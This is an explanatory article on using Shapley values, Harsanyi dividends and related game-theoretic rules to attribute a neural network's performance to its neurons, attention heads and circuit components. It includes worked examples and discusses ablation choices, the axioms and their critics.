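# Shapley Values for Neurons, Attention Heads and Circuit Components

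## Neural network components as players in a cooperative game

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing what a group achieves among its members. Each member's share is the average amount by which the group's payoff rises when that member joins. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 in *A Value for n-Person Games*. He applied it to economics in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), which divides a harvest between a landlord and the peasants who work the field. Machine-learning researchers later applied the rule to input features, training examples and the models in an ensemble. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) surveys these uses.

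The same rule works inside a single neural network, where the players are its internal parts and the payoff is either its performance on a test set or its output on one input.

### The parts of a network

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is its activation. A convolutional filter, the usual unit in image-recognition networks, slides a small grid of weights across an image and outputs a map of how strongly each spot matches the pattern its weights encode.

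Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from that vector and adds its output to it. Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs. Each attention layer consists of several attention heads, which move information from some tokens to others. MLPs are ordinary layers of neurons that work on each token separately. Some heads have recognisable functions. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that Clark and colleagues found heads in the language model BERT in 2019 that link verbs to their direct objects and others that link nouns to their determiners.

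A component is any internal part that a researcher treats as one unit. It can be a neuron, a filter, an attention head, an edge (a connection that carries one part's output to another) or an expert (one of several parallel subnetworks among which a model routes its inputs). A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a specified behaviour.

Researchers want to divide a network's output among its components partly because there are so many components to examine. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) worked with Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters before its final layer. They observed that people who visualise neurons often pick them at random, without a way to tell which ones are worth examining. Scoring every filter helps them choose which to look at first.

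A single behaviour can also be spread across several components. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) cites work in which the interpretability company Goodfire found that several heads share one simple behaviour, attending to the previous token. If four heads share a job, a researcher needs a way to measure how much each one contributes, ideally with the four amounts adding up to the whole.

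### Ablation and activation patching

To measure what a component contributes, researchers ablate it and observe what changes. Ablation replaces the component's output with a baseline, which can be a fixed value, an average or a value taken from another input, and leaves the weights unchanged. Ghorbani and Zou used each filter's mean output over a set of validation images as the baseline. *MinShap* (2026) describes a version for heads, MLP blocks or whole circuits in which the baseline is zero. The choice of baseline changes the results, sometimes substantially.

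Researchers do not retrain the network after an ablation. Ghorbani and Zou avoid it for a practical reason, because even light retraining for every set of missing filters would take far too much computation. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) give a better reason in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*. They point out that retraining shows what a new model could learn without the missing parts, whereas frozen weights show what the existing model uses.

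Activation patching is the variant in which the replacement comes from another input. The standard test case is the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which the language model GPT-2 small should continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A researcher runs the model on this clean sentence and on a corrupted one that changes the names, copies one component's activation from one run into the other, and measures the change in output. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run, and denoising does the reverse. The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct token (here "Mary") minus its score for a competing one (here "John").

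Ablating one component in an otherwise intact network gives its leave-one-out effect. This is the most common importance score in the field, and it takes two runs per input, one with the component and one without. Leave-one-out effects need not add up to the total performance, because when two components interact, removing each separately can count their joint contribution twice or miss it entirely. *Where Grokking Happens* (Yang, 2026) scored the eight attention heads of a small transformer by both single ablations and exact Shapley values. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.84, but only the Shapley values were guaranteed to sum to the performance being explained.

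### Coalitions and the value function

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a function v that assigns a number to every subset of N. For a neural network, the players are the components under study. A coalition S is a set of players that stay intact while the researcher ablates all the others. The value function v, also called the characteristic function, gives the network's score v(S) when only the players in S are intact. Parts of the network that are not players keep running.

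In Yang's game, the players are the eight attention heads of a transformer with two layers of four heads. The transformer learned to add numbers modulo 47, so every question has 47 possible answers. An absent head outputs its average over the training set. For each test question, v is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the correct answer's probability and 1/47, the probability from random guessing, with negative values set to zero. A coalition that does no better than guessing has a value of zero, and one that is certain of the right answer has a value of log₂ 47, about 5.55 bits. Yang evaluated all 256 coalitions.

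Players can be smaller than an attention head. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) defines a game within one head whose three players are the head's query, key and value, which determine what the head looks for, what it matches against and what it copies, respectively. Players in the coalition take their activations from the clean prompt and the rest take theirs from the corrupted prompt, so evaluating a coalition is an instance of activation patching.

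The marginal contribution of component i to a coalition S that does not contain it is

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S),

the change in score when i joins. It depends on which other components are present. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of two neurons that help a network when both are present or both absent, and harm it when only one is. Either neuron has a negative marginal contribution when it joins the empty coalition and a positive one when it joins the other neuron. A single number for "what this neuron adds" therefore has to be some kind of average over circumstances.

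Game theory texts usually set v(∅), the score of the empty coalition, to zero. A network with every player ablated still outputs something, and a classifier in that state may still reach chance accuracy. The total divided among the players is therefore v(N) − v(∅), the gain of the intact network over the fully ablated one. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) write the total this way in *Beyond Shapley Values*. They also insist that the choice of v comes before the choice of averaging rule, and that no averaging rule can repair a badly chosen v.

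### Two forms of the Shapley value

Imagine that the researcher starts from the fully ablated network and restores the components one at a time, in random order. Each component receives the change in score at the moment of its restoration. Its Shapley value is the average of that amount over all n! orderings:

φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ over all orderings π of [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ],

where P is the set of components that come before i in the ordering π. Shapley's own gloss, from 1967, is a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

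Many orderings place the same set of components ahead of i, and collecting them gives a sum over subsets:

φ(i) = Σ over all S not containing i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The weight is the fraction of orderings in which the members of S come before i and all other components come after it. The members of S can be arranged in |S|! ways and the components after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, out of n! orderings in total. The subset and ordering forms therefore always give the same value. The subset form is suited to exact computation and the ordering form to sampling.

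Ghorbani and Zou write the subset weight differently, as 1/n divided by the number of coalitions of size |S| that leave out i. This form shows that the formula averages a component's marginal contributions over all coalitions of each size, then averages the results over the n possible sizes, from 0 to n − 1, with equal weight. Badly damaged networks therefore count as much as nearly intact ones. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and in a game among all of them, half of the weight falls on networks that have lost more than half of the other heads. The formula does not settle whether a researcher should care how a head behaves in such a network.

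Shapley derived the rule from a short list of conditions, or axioms, and proved that no other rule satisfies them all. His proof does not establish whether those conditions suit a neural network.

### Three heads, worked in full

Suppose a model has three attention heads of interest, A, B and C. The logit difference v is 3 when the coalition of intact heads is {A, C}, {B, C} or {A, B, C}, and 0 for every other coalition, including the empty one. For example, A and B might each find the right name, and C might write it into the output. C then needs either A or B, but having both doesn't increase the logit difference further.

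Three heads have six orderings. Each row of the table gives every head's marginal contribution as the researcher restores the heads from left to right.

| Ordering | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Sum | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Shapley value (sum ÷ 6) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

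In every ordering that does not begin with C, adding C completes the mechanism, so C receives the full credit of 3. A receives that credit only when C is already in place and B is not, which happens in one of the six orderings.

The subset form gives the same result with less writing. For three players, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single head and 1/3 for the pair. A's marginal contribution is 3 when it joins {C} and 0 everywhere else, so its value is 3 × 1/6 = 0.5. C contributes 3 to each of {A}, {B} and {A, B}, so its value is 3 × 1/6 + 3 × 1/6 + 3 × 1/3 = 2. The three values add up to 3, the logit difference of the intact model.

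This game has the same structure as a market in Shapley's 1967 paper, in which some traders own a right glove, others own a left glove, and a pair sells for one dollar. With two right gloves and one left, the owner of the left glove gets 0.667 and the others get 0.167 each. If the price is three dollars instead, the left-glove owner is equivalent to C and the other two traders to A and B.

Head A has a positive Shapley value even though removing it alone leaves the logit difference at 3. The later comparison with one-at-a-time patching uses the same three heads.

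### Harsanyi dividends

The values 2, 0.5 and 0.5 do not show why A and B have such low values, because they would be the same if all three heads worked separately and differed only in strength. A finer decomposition of v distinguishes the two cases. According to *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015), the economist John Harsanyi introduced this decomposition in 1959.

The Harsanyi dividend of a coalition is the part of its score that belongs to the set jointly and to none of its smaller subsets. To compute it, start with the smallest coalitions and work upwards, subtracting at each step everything that smaller subsets already account for. When v(∅) is 0, a single head's dividend is its score alone, d(A) = v(A). For a pair,

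d(AC) = v(AC) − v(A) − v(C),

and for a trio,

d(ABC) = v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C).

The signs alternate with subset size, and the same pattern continues for larger coalitions. The dividends in the three-head game are as follows.

| Coalition | Score v | Dividend d | Equal share per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A}, {B}, {C} | 0 each | 0 each | 0 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {A, C} | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
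| {B, C} | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| {A, B, C} | 3 | −3 | −1 |

The trio's dividend is negative because A and B duplicate each other. The dividends of the two working pairs sum to 6, but the intact model's value is 3, so the trio's dividend is −3.

A component's Shapley value is the sum of its equal shares of every dividend it takes part in:

φ(i) = Σ over all coalitions T containing i of d(T) / |T|.

Head A belongs to the pair {A, C} and to the trio, so it gets 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Head B gets the same. Head C belongs to both pairs and the trio, so it gets 1.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.

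The random orderings explain why the shares are equal. The score of any coalition is the sum of the dividends of all the sets inside it, so the dividend of a set T enters the score when its last member is restored, and that member is credited with it. Every member of T is equally likely to come last, so on average each is credited with 1/|T| of the dividend. In the ordering C, A, B, for example, A completes the pair {A, C} and is credited with 3. B then completes both {B, C} and the trio and is credited with 3 and −3, for a total of 0, as in the table of orderings.

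Rozemberczki and colleagues work through a three-player game that is a convenient test for code that computes Shapley values. Players 1, 2 and 3 score 7, 11 and 14 alone. Players 1 and 2 together score 18, players 1 and 3 score 21, players 2 and 3 score 23, and all three score 25. The Shapley values are 32/6, 50/6 and 68/6. Most of the value is individual, and the only nonzero joint dividends are −2 for players 2 and 3 and −5 for all three. Player 1 therefore gets its solo score plus a third of the three-player dividend, which is 7 − 5/3 = 32/6.

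### The number of evaluations

Computing exact Shapley values for n components requires evaluating v on all 2ⁿ subsets, including the empty one, because every subset's score enters the marginal contribution of at least one component. The same scores can be reused for every component, so the total is 2ⁿ evaluations. Each evaluation runs the network on all the inputs that v averages over, which may be the whole test set.

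In small games, every coalition can be evaluated. Yang evaluated all 256 coalitions of eight heads for each version of the network, and Aghilar and colleagues evaluated all 1,024 coalitions of ten heads from the IOI circuit in GPT-2. Each additional component doubles the number of coalitions, which reaches about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and has more than five thousand digits for the filters of Inception-v3. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, describe the usual approximation, averaging marginal contributions over a limited number of random orderings.

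## Checking that the Shapley axioms fit the question

Computing Shapley values takes many runs of the network, so it is worth first checking whether the answer a researcher wants should satisfy the Shapley axioms. Each axiom is a condition on a rule φ, which turns a game v into one number per component.

| Axiom | Exact statement |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The values φ(i) of all components sum to v(N) − v(∅). |
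| Symmetry | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φ(i) = φ(j). |
| Null player | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S without i, then φ(i) = 0. |
| Additivity | For two games v and w with the same players, i's value in the game v + w is its value in v plus its value in w. |

According to *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), Shapley's 1953 paper used only three axioms because his "carrier" axiom covered both efficiency and the null player. Many later texts replace additivity with linearity, which also makes the values scale with the score.

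### Why only one rule satisfies all four

The proof starts from unanimity games, in which a coalition scores a fixed amount c if it contains every member of some set T, and 0 otherwise. Components outside T never change the score, so the null player axiom gives them 0. The members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal values, and efficiency makes those values sum to c. Each member therefore gets c/|T|.

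Every other game is a sum of unanimity games, because a coalition's score, after subtracting v(∅), is the sum of the Harsanyi dividends of the sets inside it. Each set T contributes one unanimity game with c equal to its dividend d(T). For example, the three-head game is the sum of a game worth 3 on {A, C}, one worth 3 on {B, C}, and one worth −3 on all three heads. By additivity, i's value must be the sum of its equal shares of the dividends, which is the Shapley value. The average over random orderings satisfies all four axioms, so exactly one rule satisfies them.

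The first three axioms settle only the simple games. Additivity extends the answer to everything else, and most of the criticism concerns it.

### What each axiom means for a network

Under the efficiency axiom, the values are shares of a total, v(N) − v(∅). Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, scored the attention heads of XLM-R, a multilingual language model, and defined v as validation accuracy minus the accuracy with all heads removed. Ghorbani and Zou write that the values sum to V(N), which is true only if the fully ablated network scores zero. For their Inception-v3, which chooses among 1,000 classes, the difference is negligible. Their SqueezeNet classified faces as male or female with 98% accuracy. If it still got half the faces right with every filter ablated, the values would sum to 48 points, and a filter worth 4.8 points would account for a tenth of the total, compared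 with about a twentieth if the total were 98. Subtracting a constant from v leaves every marginal contribution unchanged, as *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) notes, so the filter's own value is the same either way.

Symmetry gives the same value to two heads that have the same effect in every coalition. Without it, rules that need far fewer evaluations become available. For example, a researcher could restore the heads once, in a fixed order, and credit each with the resulting gain. This takes n + 1 evaluations and satisfies the other three axioms, but the credit depends on the order chosen. Some papers mistakenly leave symmetry out of their justification. Held and Yang rely on a 2017 result by Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the feature-scoring method SHAP, that only Shapley values have three properties called local accuracy, missingness and consistency. *The Many Shapley Values for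 Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample. For a product of three inputs that all equal 1, a fixed ordering has all three properties but assigns all the credit to the last input, whereas the Shapley value gives each input a third. Held and Yang's computation is unaffected, but its justification also needs symmetry.

The null player axiom gives zero to a component that never changes the score, such as a neuron whose weights are all zero. Whether a component is a null player can depend on the ablation. A head that outputs the same vector on every input is a null player if the baseline is its mean output, but may not be one if the baseline is zero. The converse of the axiom is false, so a Shapley value of zero does not show that a component does nothing. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives a game in which the score is 1 for the coalitions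 {1} and {2, 3} and 0 for all others. All three players have a Shapley value of zero, although each changes the score in some coalitions.

Additivity lets a researcher compute values for each prompt and average them, provided that the overall score is the average of the prompts' scores, as with mean logit difference, mean loss and accuracy. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of several hospitals that use the same model but cannot share their test data. Each hospital computes the neurons' values on its own patients, and adding up a neuron's values across hospitals gives its value for the summed metric.

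Metrics that are not sums or averages over prompts do not qualify. Examples are the F1 score, perplexity (the exponential of the mean loss) and any score that someone clips after averaging. Suppose that heads A and B have these logit differences on two prompts, with 0 when both are ablated:

| Intact heads | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average | Average, negatives set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
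| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley values (A, B) | 2, 0 | −1, 3 | 0.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

The Shapley values for the plain average equal the averages of the two prompts' Shapley values. Clipping the average turns a threefold difference between the heads into a tie, and no average of the per-prompt values gives that result.

### The case against the axioms

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that satisfying the axioms does not make Shapley values good explanations. They write about input features, and some of their premises apply to components better than others.

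The difficulties begin with the value function. Scoring a coalition of features requires deciding what the model receives in place of the missing ones. One option is to average the output over realistic inputs that share the known features. A feature that the model never uses can then receive credit because it helps to predict one that the model does use. The other option is to fill in the missing features independently of the known ones, which can create impossible inputs. If a model's third feature is always the product of the first two, replacing it alone produces an input unlike anything in the training data, and the score depends on how the model extrapolates. The first difficulty mostly disappears for components, because a researcher can set an activation directly instead of inferring it from the others. The second remains, since a network with half of its heads set to their baselines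 may pass internal vectors to later layers that never arose in training.

Kumar and colleagues also object that credit depends on what counts as a player. They show that adding an exact copy of a feature to a model changes the scores of all the features, although the model's predictions stay the same. The objection applies fully to model components. In the three-head game, A and B are duplicates. If a researcher treats them as one player, that player and C get 1.5 each. If A and B are separate players, they get 1 between them and C gets 2.

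Two modified rules address this, and both give up symmetry. The rule from Frye and colleagues, which Kumar and colleagues discuss, averages only over orderings that place causes before their effects. A network's layers give such an order, but the result depends heavily on it. C gets all 3 if A and B always come before it, and nothing if it comes first. The Owen value, which Naudot and colleagues describe, applies the Shapley rule first between groups of players and then within each group. With A and B in one group, C gets 1.5 and A and B get 0.75 each, so the group's total matches the value of the merged player. But the researcher has to know the groups beforehand, and two heads with identical effects can get different values if they belong to different groups.

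Kumar and colleagues also question additivity. They quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who called it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms in their list. Adding two games has no obvious meaning, so it is unclear why a fair rule should respect the sum. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a model that multiplies d independent features, each with mean zero. The score is zero unless every feature is present, so each gets 1/d of the output, even if one is far larger than the rest. Similarly, if four heads work in sequence and the output needs all of them, each gets a quarter. Equal shares are a reasonable measure of how much depends on each head, but they don't show how the heads' jobs differ.

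Their last premise concerns the people who use the scores. An explanation usually answers why one thing happened instead of another, but a Shapley value averages over many such contrasts, most of which nobody asked about. It also doesn't show what to do. In their example, a person's score is 2 − (x − 1)² and x is 1. The feature has a Shapley value of 2, which suggests that raising x would help, but the score is already at its maximum. For components, the obvious action is ablation, and the Shapley value can mislead there too. Naudot and colleagues show that, of the rules they compare, only the leave-one-out effect always has the same sign as the change from removing a component. The Shapley value is guaranteed to have that sign only if adding components always raises the score, which is often not true in real networks. Unlike the person in the example, a researcher can test the effect directly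 by removing the component.

### Replies to the criticism

Neyman's *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (1989) weakens the objection to additivity by proving that the axioms need to hold only for the subgames of v and for sums and differences of these. For a network, a subgame is the same network and metric with some components permanently ablated, so the proof does not require adding unrelated games. The Shapley value also follows without additivity, from efficiency, symmetry and the condition that a component's value depends only on its own marginal contributions. Few researchers would reject that condition for heads or neurons. Sundararajan and Najmi defend linearity, arguing that if a model is a sum of parts, its attributions should be the sums of the parts' attributions.

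Other critics blame the Shapley value for faults that come from the characteristic function, v. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) reports that features relevant to a prediction can get a value of zero while irrelevant ones get nonzero values, and concludes that the approach is fundamentally flawed. Naudot and colleagues, citing later work, attribute the fault to v. Sundararajan and Najmi show how this happens. The axioms constrain the game, and a feature that the model ignores may still matter in a game built from averages over correlated data.

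This reply justifies the formula, but citing the axioms still supports only the averaging step, not a paper's choice of players, metric and ablation.

### The Banzhaf value and semivalues

The best-known alternative gives up efficiency. The Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf proposed for voting systems in 1965, averages a component's marginal contributions with equal weight on every coalition:

β(i) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ over all S not containing i of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

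In the three-head game, each head can join four coalitions, so each marginal contribution gets a weight of 1/4. Heads A and B each have one nonzero marginal contribution of 3, which gives them 0.75 each. C has three contributions of 3, which give it 2.25. The total is 3.75, but the heads together produce a logit difference of 3.

| Rule | Axiom it gives up | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
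| Shapley | none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Banzhaf | efficiency | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| Owen, with A and B grouped | symmetry | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Orderings with C last | symmetry | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The Banzhaf value gives each member of a set T the dividend d(T) divided by 2 to the power |T| − 1. The members of a pair therefore receive all of its dividend between them, but the members of a trio receive only three quarters. Here the trio's dividend is −3 and its members receive −2.25 in total, and the missing −0.75 accounts for the excess. The missing share grows quickly with the size of the set, and the members of a ten-head set receive about 2% of its dividend.

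The Shapley and Banzhaf values can rank components differently. Suppose five heads together add 1.5 to the logit difference, but only when all five are intact, and a sixth head adds 0.2 regardless of the others. Each of the five has a Shapley value of 0.3, which ranks it above the sixth, but a Banzhaf value of about 0.09, which ranks it below.

*Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) lists 2-efficiency as the Banzhaf value's replacement for efficiency. This property means that when two players are merged into one, the merged player's value is the sum of their separate values. A and B each have a value of 0.75, so merging them gives a player with a value of 1.5. This partly answers the objection about duplicates, although C's value still changes from 2.25 to 1.5.

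Both rules are semivalues. *Value theory without efficiency* (Dubey, Neyman and Weber, 1981) introduced this family, which keeps all of Shapley's axioms except possibly efficiency. In a game with finitely many players, a semivalue is a weighted average of marginal contributions in which the weight of a coalition depends only on its size. The Shapley value gives every size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf value gives more weight to middle sizes because most coalitions are of middle size. The leave-one-out effect puts all the weight on the largest coalition, and the solo effect puts it all on the empty one. The choice of semivalue therefore determines how damaged the network is when a researcher measures a component.

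The best value for ranking components seems to depend on the task. In *Using Cooperative Game Theory to Prune Neural Networks*, Diaz-Ortiz, Kempinski and colleagues (2023) compared the Shapley and Banzhaf values with a biased Banzhaf value, which keeps each of the other neurons with probability d instead of one half. They used the rankings to remove neurons from LeNet5, a small digit classifier. When they removed the neurons in a single step, the biased version with d set to 0.225 did best and the plain Banzhaf value did poorly. When they removed neurons in small steps and recomputed the values each time, the plain Banzhaf and Shapley values beat the biased one. Shapley rankings also beat Banzhaf rankings on two small text classifiers. For tree models, *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) reports that Banzhaf and Shapley rankings are often similar, but it ranks input features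 rather than components.

### When efficiency matters

The efficiency axiom matters if anyone will add the values up or divide by their total. *Circuit Fingerprints* uses the values of a head's query, key and value channels as weights to divide the head's importance among its incoming connections, so the three values have to sum to the head's total. A claim such as "head C accounts for two thirds of the effect" also needs efficiency. C's Banzhaf value would be 60% of the sum of the Banzhaf values and 75% of the actual logit difference, and neither figure is a share in the ordinary sense.

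A researcher who only wants to choose the top 20 filters to visualise, or to find heads with negative values, does not need the efficiency axiom. Held and Yang stop measuring once fewer than half of the heads remain, so their estimates need not sum to the total. They don't need that sum, because they use only the signs to decide which heads to remove. Without efficiency, the choice of semivalue depends on which coalition sizes resemble the network the researcher cares about. Where the sampling allows it, computing a second semivalue from the same runs shows whether the top of the list changes with that choice.

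## Choosing the players, the output measure and the ablation

Applying the Shapley formula to a network requires first defining a game by choosing which components are players, which number v returns and what replaces the output of an absent component. Changing any of these choices changes the quantity that the formula estimates, so two papers can report different quantities as "the Shapley value" of the same head in the same model. Sundararajan and Najmi compared several ways of building a game from a model's input features and wrote that these "give very different results, rendering the uniqueness result meaningless".

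### Which components are players

Components that are not players still affect the players' Shapley values. In the three-head game, A and B get 0.5 each and C gets 2. If the researcher leaves A out of the list of players but keeps it intact throughout, C gets 3 and B gets 0, because B adds nothing when A is present. If A is instead ablated throughout, B and C get 1.5 each, because neither has any effect without the other.

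Aghilar and colleagues took ten heads from the IOI circuit, covering five of its roles. GPT-2 small has 134 other heads. If those keep running, any backup among them (a head that takes over when another is ablated) is always available, as A is in the first case. In a game among all 144 heads, many coalitions exclude the backups, so the same ten heads can get quite different values.

Playing a separate game in each layer takes less computation than playing one game over the whole network, but the resulting values shouldn't be added across layers, because they can count a chain of components once for every layer it passes through. Suppose a head in layer 1 finds a name, a head in layer 5 copies it, and they add 2 to the logit difference only when both are intact. In the layer 1 game, the layer 5 head is always intact, so the layer 1 head gets the full 2. The layer 5 head gets 2 in its own game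 for the same reason. In a game over both layers, they get 1 each.

The finer the players, the more care is needed over what ablating them does. Removing a head's output also changes the attention patterns of later heads, which are computed from their inputs. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes an alternative that records every head's attention weights in a first run and reuses them in the ablated run, so that only the content the heads move can change. Results there were similar with and without the reused weights. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits in the larger Pythia language models kept 35–90% accuracy when zero ablation applied to whole components, but at most 0.5% when it applied to individual edges, the connections between components. Edge ablation removes much more of the network because it also cuts connections outside the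 circuit between components that stay intact.

### SHAP values from a classifier are a different game

Some papers report SHAP values for attention heads without ablating any part of the language model. They train a separate classifier on measurements of the heads and divide the classifier's prediction among its input features. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, measure how widely each head spreads its attention and use this to predict whether the model's answer is right. Their SHAP analysis shows that heads in the middle layers are the most useful for that prediction. The players are the input features of a logistic regression, and v is its output.

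A head's attention can predict that an answer will be right even if the head doesn't help produce it. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*. They clustered the attention patterns of StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, and trained a classifier to predict from each head's cluster whether the model would complete a piece of Java code correctly. The classifier was right 55–70% of the time, depending on the task. They then set heads to zero, starting with those that had the most extreme SHAP values.

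Removing a few of the heads with the most positive values raised the model's accuracy, and so did removing a few with the most negative values. On the task of predicting the end of a line, the gain reached 271 completions for the largest model, in a test on 1,000 prompts it had answered correctly and 1,000 it had not. If the values measured contributions to accuracy, removing the most positive heads should have lowered it. Removing a few hundred heads of either kind made accuracy collapse, much faster than removing random heads did. The classifier's values therefore identified heads that matter, but their signs did not predict the effect of ablation.

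### Which number v records

Most games score the network by its logit difference, its loss or its accuracy. These measures saturate in different places, so the choice of measure changes how credit is divided among the players. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and its logit difference is −1 when heads A and B are both ablated. Restoring head A adds 5 to it and restoring head B adds 2, independently of each other.

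| Measure | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 67% |
| Minus the log loss | −1.31 | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.002 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 61% |
| Accuracy on this prompt | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

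Each head does exactly the same thing in every row, but only the logit difference keeps their effects separate. On the other measures, either head alone comes close to the maximum, so restoring the second adds little and the heads look redundant. A negative Harsanyi dividend for two heads can therefore come from the measure instead of the network.

The logit difference ignores every token except the two it compares. A badly damaged network that puts all its probability on some third word can have a logit difference of zero, the same as a network that gives Mary and John equal probability. The log loss distinguishes these cases, but it can grow without limit. The Shapley average gives heavy weight to badly damaged networks, so a few that are confidently wrong can dominate it.

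Class recall is the share of images of one class that the network labels correctly. Researchers use it to find filters that matter for a particular class, such as zebras. With every filter ablated, recall is often 0 or 1, because a network whose filters all output constants gives every image the same label. Recall for that label is then 1, so the filters' values for that class sum to zero or less. Recall for every other class starts at 0. Comparing a filter's values across classes is misleading unless the researcher reports v(∅), the recall with all filters ablated, for each class.

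A loss also needs a target. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses the intact model's predictions instead of the correct answers. No ablation can then improve on the intact network, and a head that causes mistakes looks useful, because removing it changes the predictions. This target suits studies of how the model arrives at its outputs, but the correct answers are better for finding harmful components.

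### Games that never measure the output

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, computes a coalition's value from its heads' attention patterns, not from the network's output. For each of 500 maths word problems, the method keeps every head in the model and records which token each head attends to most at every position. The sequence of attended positions is the head's symbol for that problem. The coalition's value is the joint entropy H of its heads' symbols, which measures how much the symbols vary from problem to problem.

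A head whose attention varies a lot scores highly in the entropy game even if later layers don't use its output. On prompts of equal length, a head that always attends to the previous token has zero entropy, however much the model relies on it. The null player axiom holds for this game, but that doesn't establish which heads affect the model's answers.

The dividends also have a sign error. The paper prints the usual definition, an alternating sum over subsets, which for two heads i and j gives

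d(ij) = H(ij) − H(i) − H(j) = −I(i; j),

where I is the mutual information, or how much one head's symbol reveals about the other's. The paper instead writes H(i) + H(j) − H(ij) and gets +I. The discrepancy goes back to the derivation in its appendix, which arrives at a coalition energy of −H plus a constant for each head and on the next line rewrites it as +H plus a constant. Starting from −H would give the positive pair dividends, but each head's individual term would then be −H(i), apart from the constant.

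The paper's pruning score, H(i) + ½ Σ I(i; j), takes its first term from one sign convention and its second from the other. Suppose two identical heads each have an entropy of 6. Their joint entropy is also 6, so each head's Shapley value is 3, but the paper's score gives each head 9. The score raises a head's value for duplicating others, when a consistent calculation with +H would lower it.

Nearly all the pair dividends for the first layer of BERT are about 6.215, which is ln 500, the largest entropy that 500 examples can produce. A head reaches this maximum when its symbol is different on every problem. The paper takes the pair values as evidence of uniform redundancy, but any two such heads have a mutual information of exactly ln 500, whatever they do. Three such heads have a dividend of −ln 500 for the same reason, so the negative values that the paper finds for every trio may largely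 reflect the sample size. The score also drops all dividends of three or more heads because the paper considers them weak or redundant, yet the one it quotes for GPT-2 is −5.403, about as large in magnitude as the pair dividends, which run from 5.4 to 6.2.

Removing the 20% of GPT-2's heads with the lowest scores raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing 20% at random raised it to about 38. When Bouchaffra removed fewer than about 12% of the heads, random removal sometimes did better. The score therefore gives some indication of which heads GPT-2 can do without, but it does not measure their contribution to the output.

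*SHAPE* (2026) makes a similar substitution more openly. It scores the experts in a mixture-of-experts model from records of which ones activate together on a task, because running the model on many coalitions would be too slow for the intended use. It divides each group's credit equally among its members, and describes the result as an approximation that does not aim to recover the exact Shapley value.

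### Five ways to ablate a component

Li and Janson distinguish several ways to replace a component's output. The table lists the five most common and how each can give later layers inputs unlike those they normally receive.

| Ablation | Replacement on a prompt x | What can be unusual about it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Later layers lose any constant part that they normally always receive |
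| Mean | The component's average output over a reference set | The average may be a value that no prompt produces |
| Resample | Its output on another prompt, chosen at random | The value is natural but may contradict the intact components |
| Counterfactual | Its output on a prompt paired with x, such as the same sentence with other names | The contradiction is limited to what differs between the two prompts |
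| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest average loss | The conflict is as small as a constant allows |

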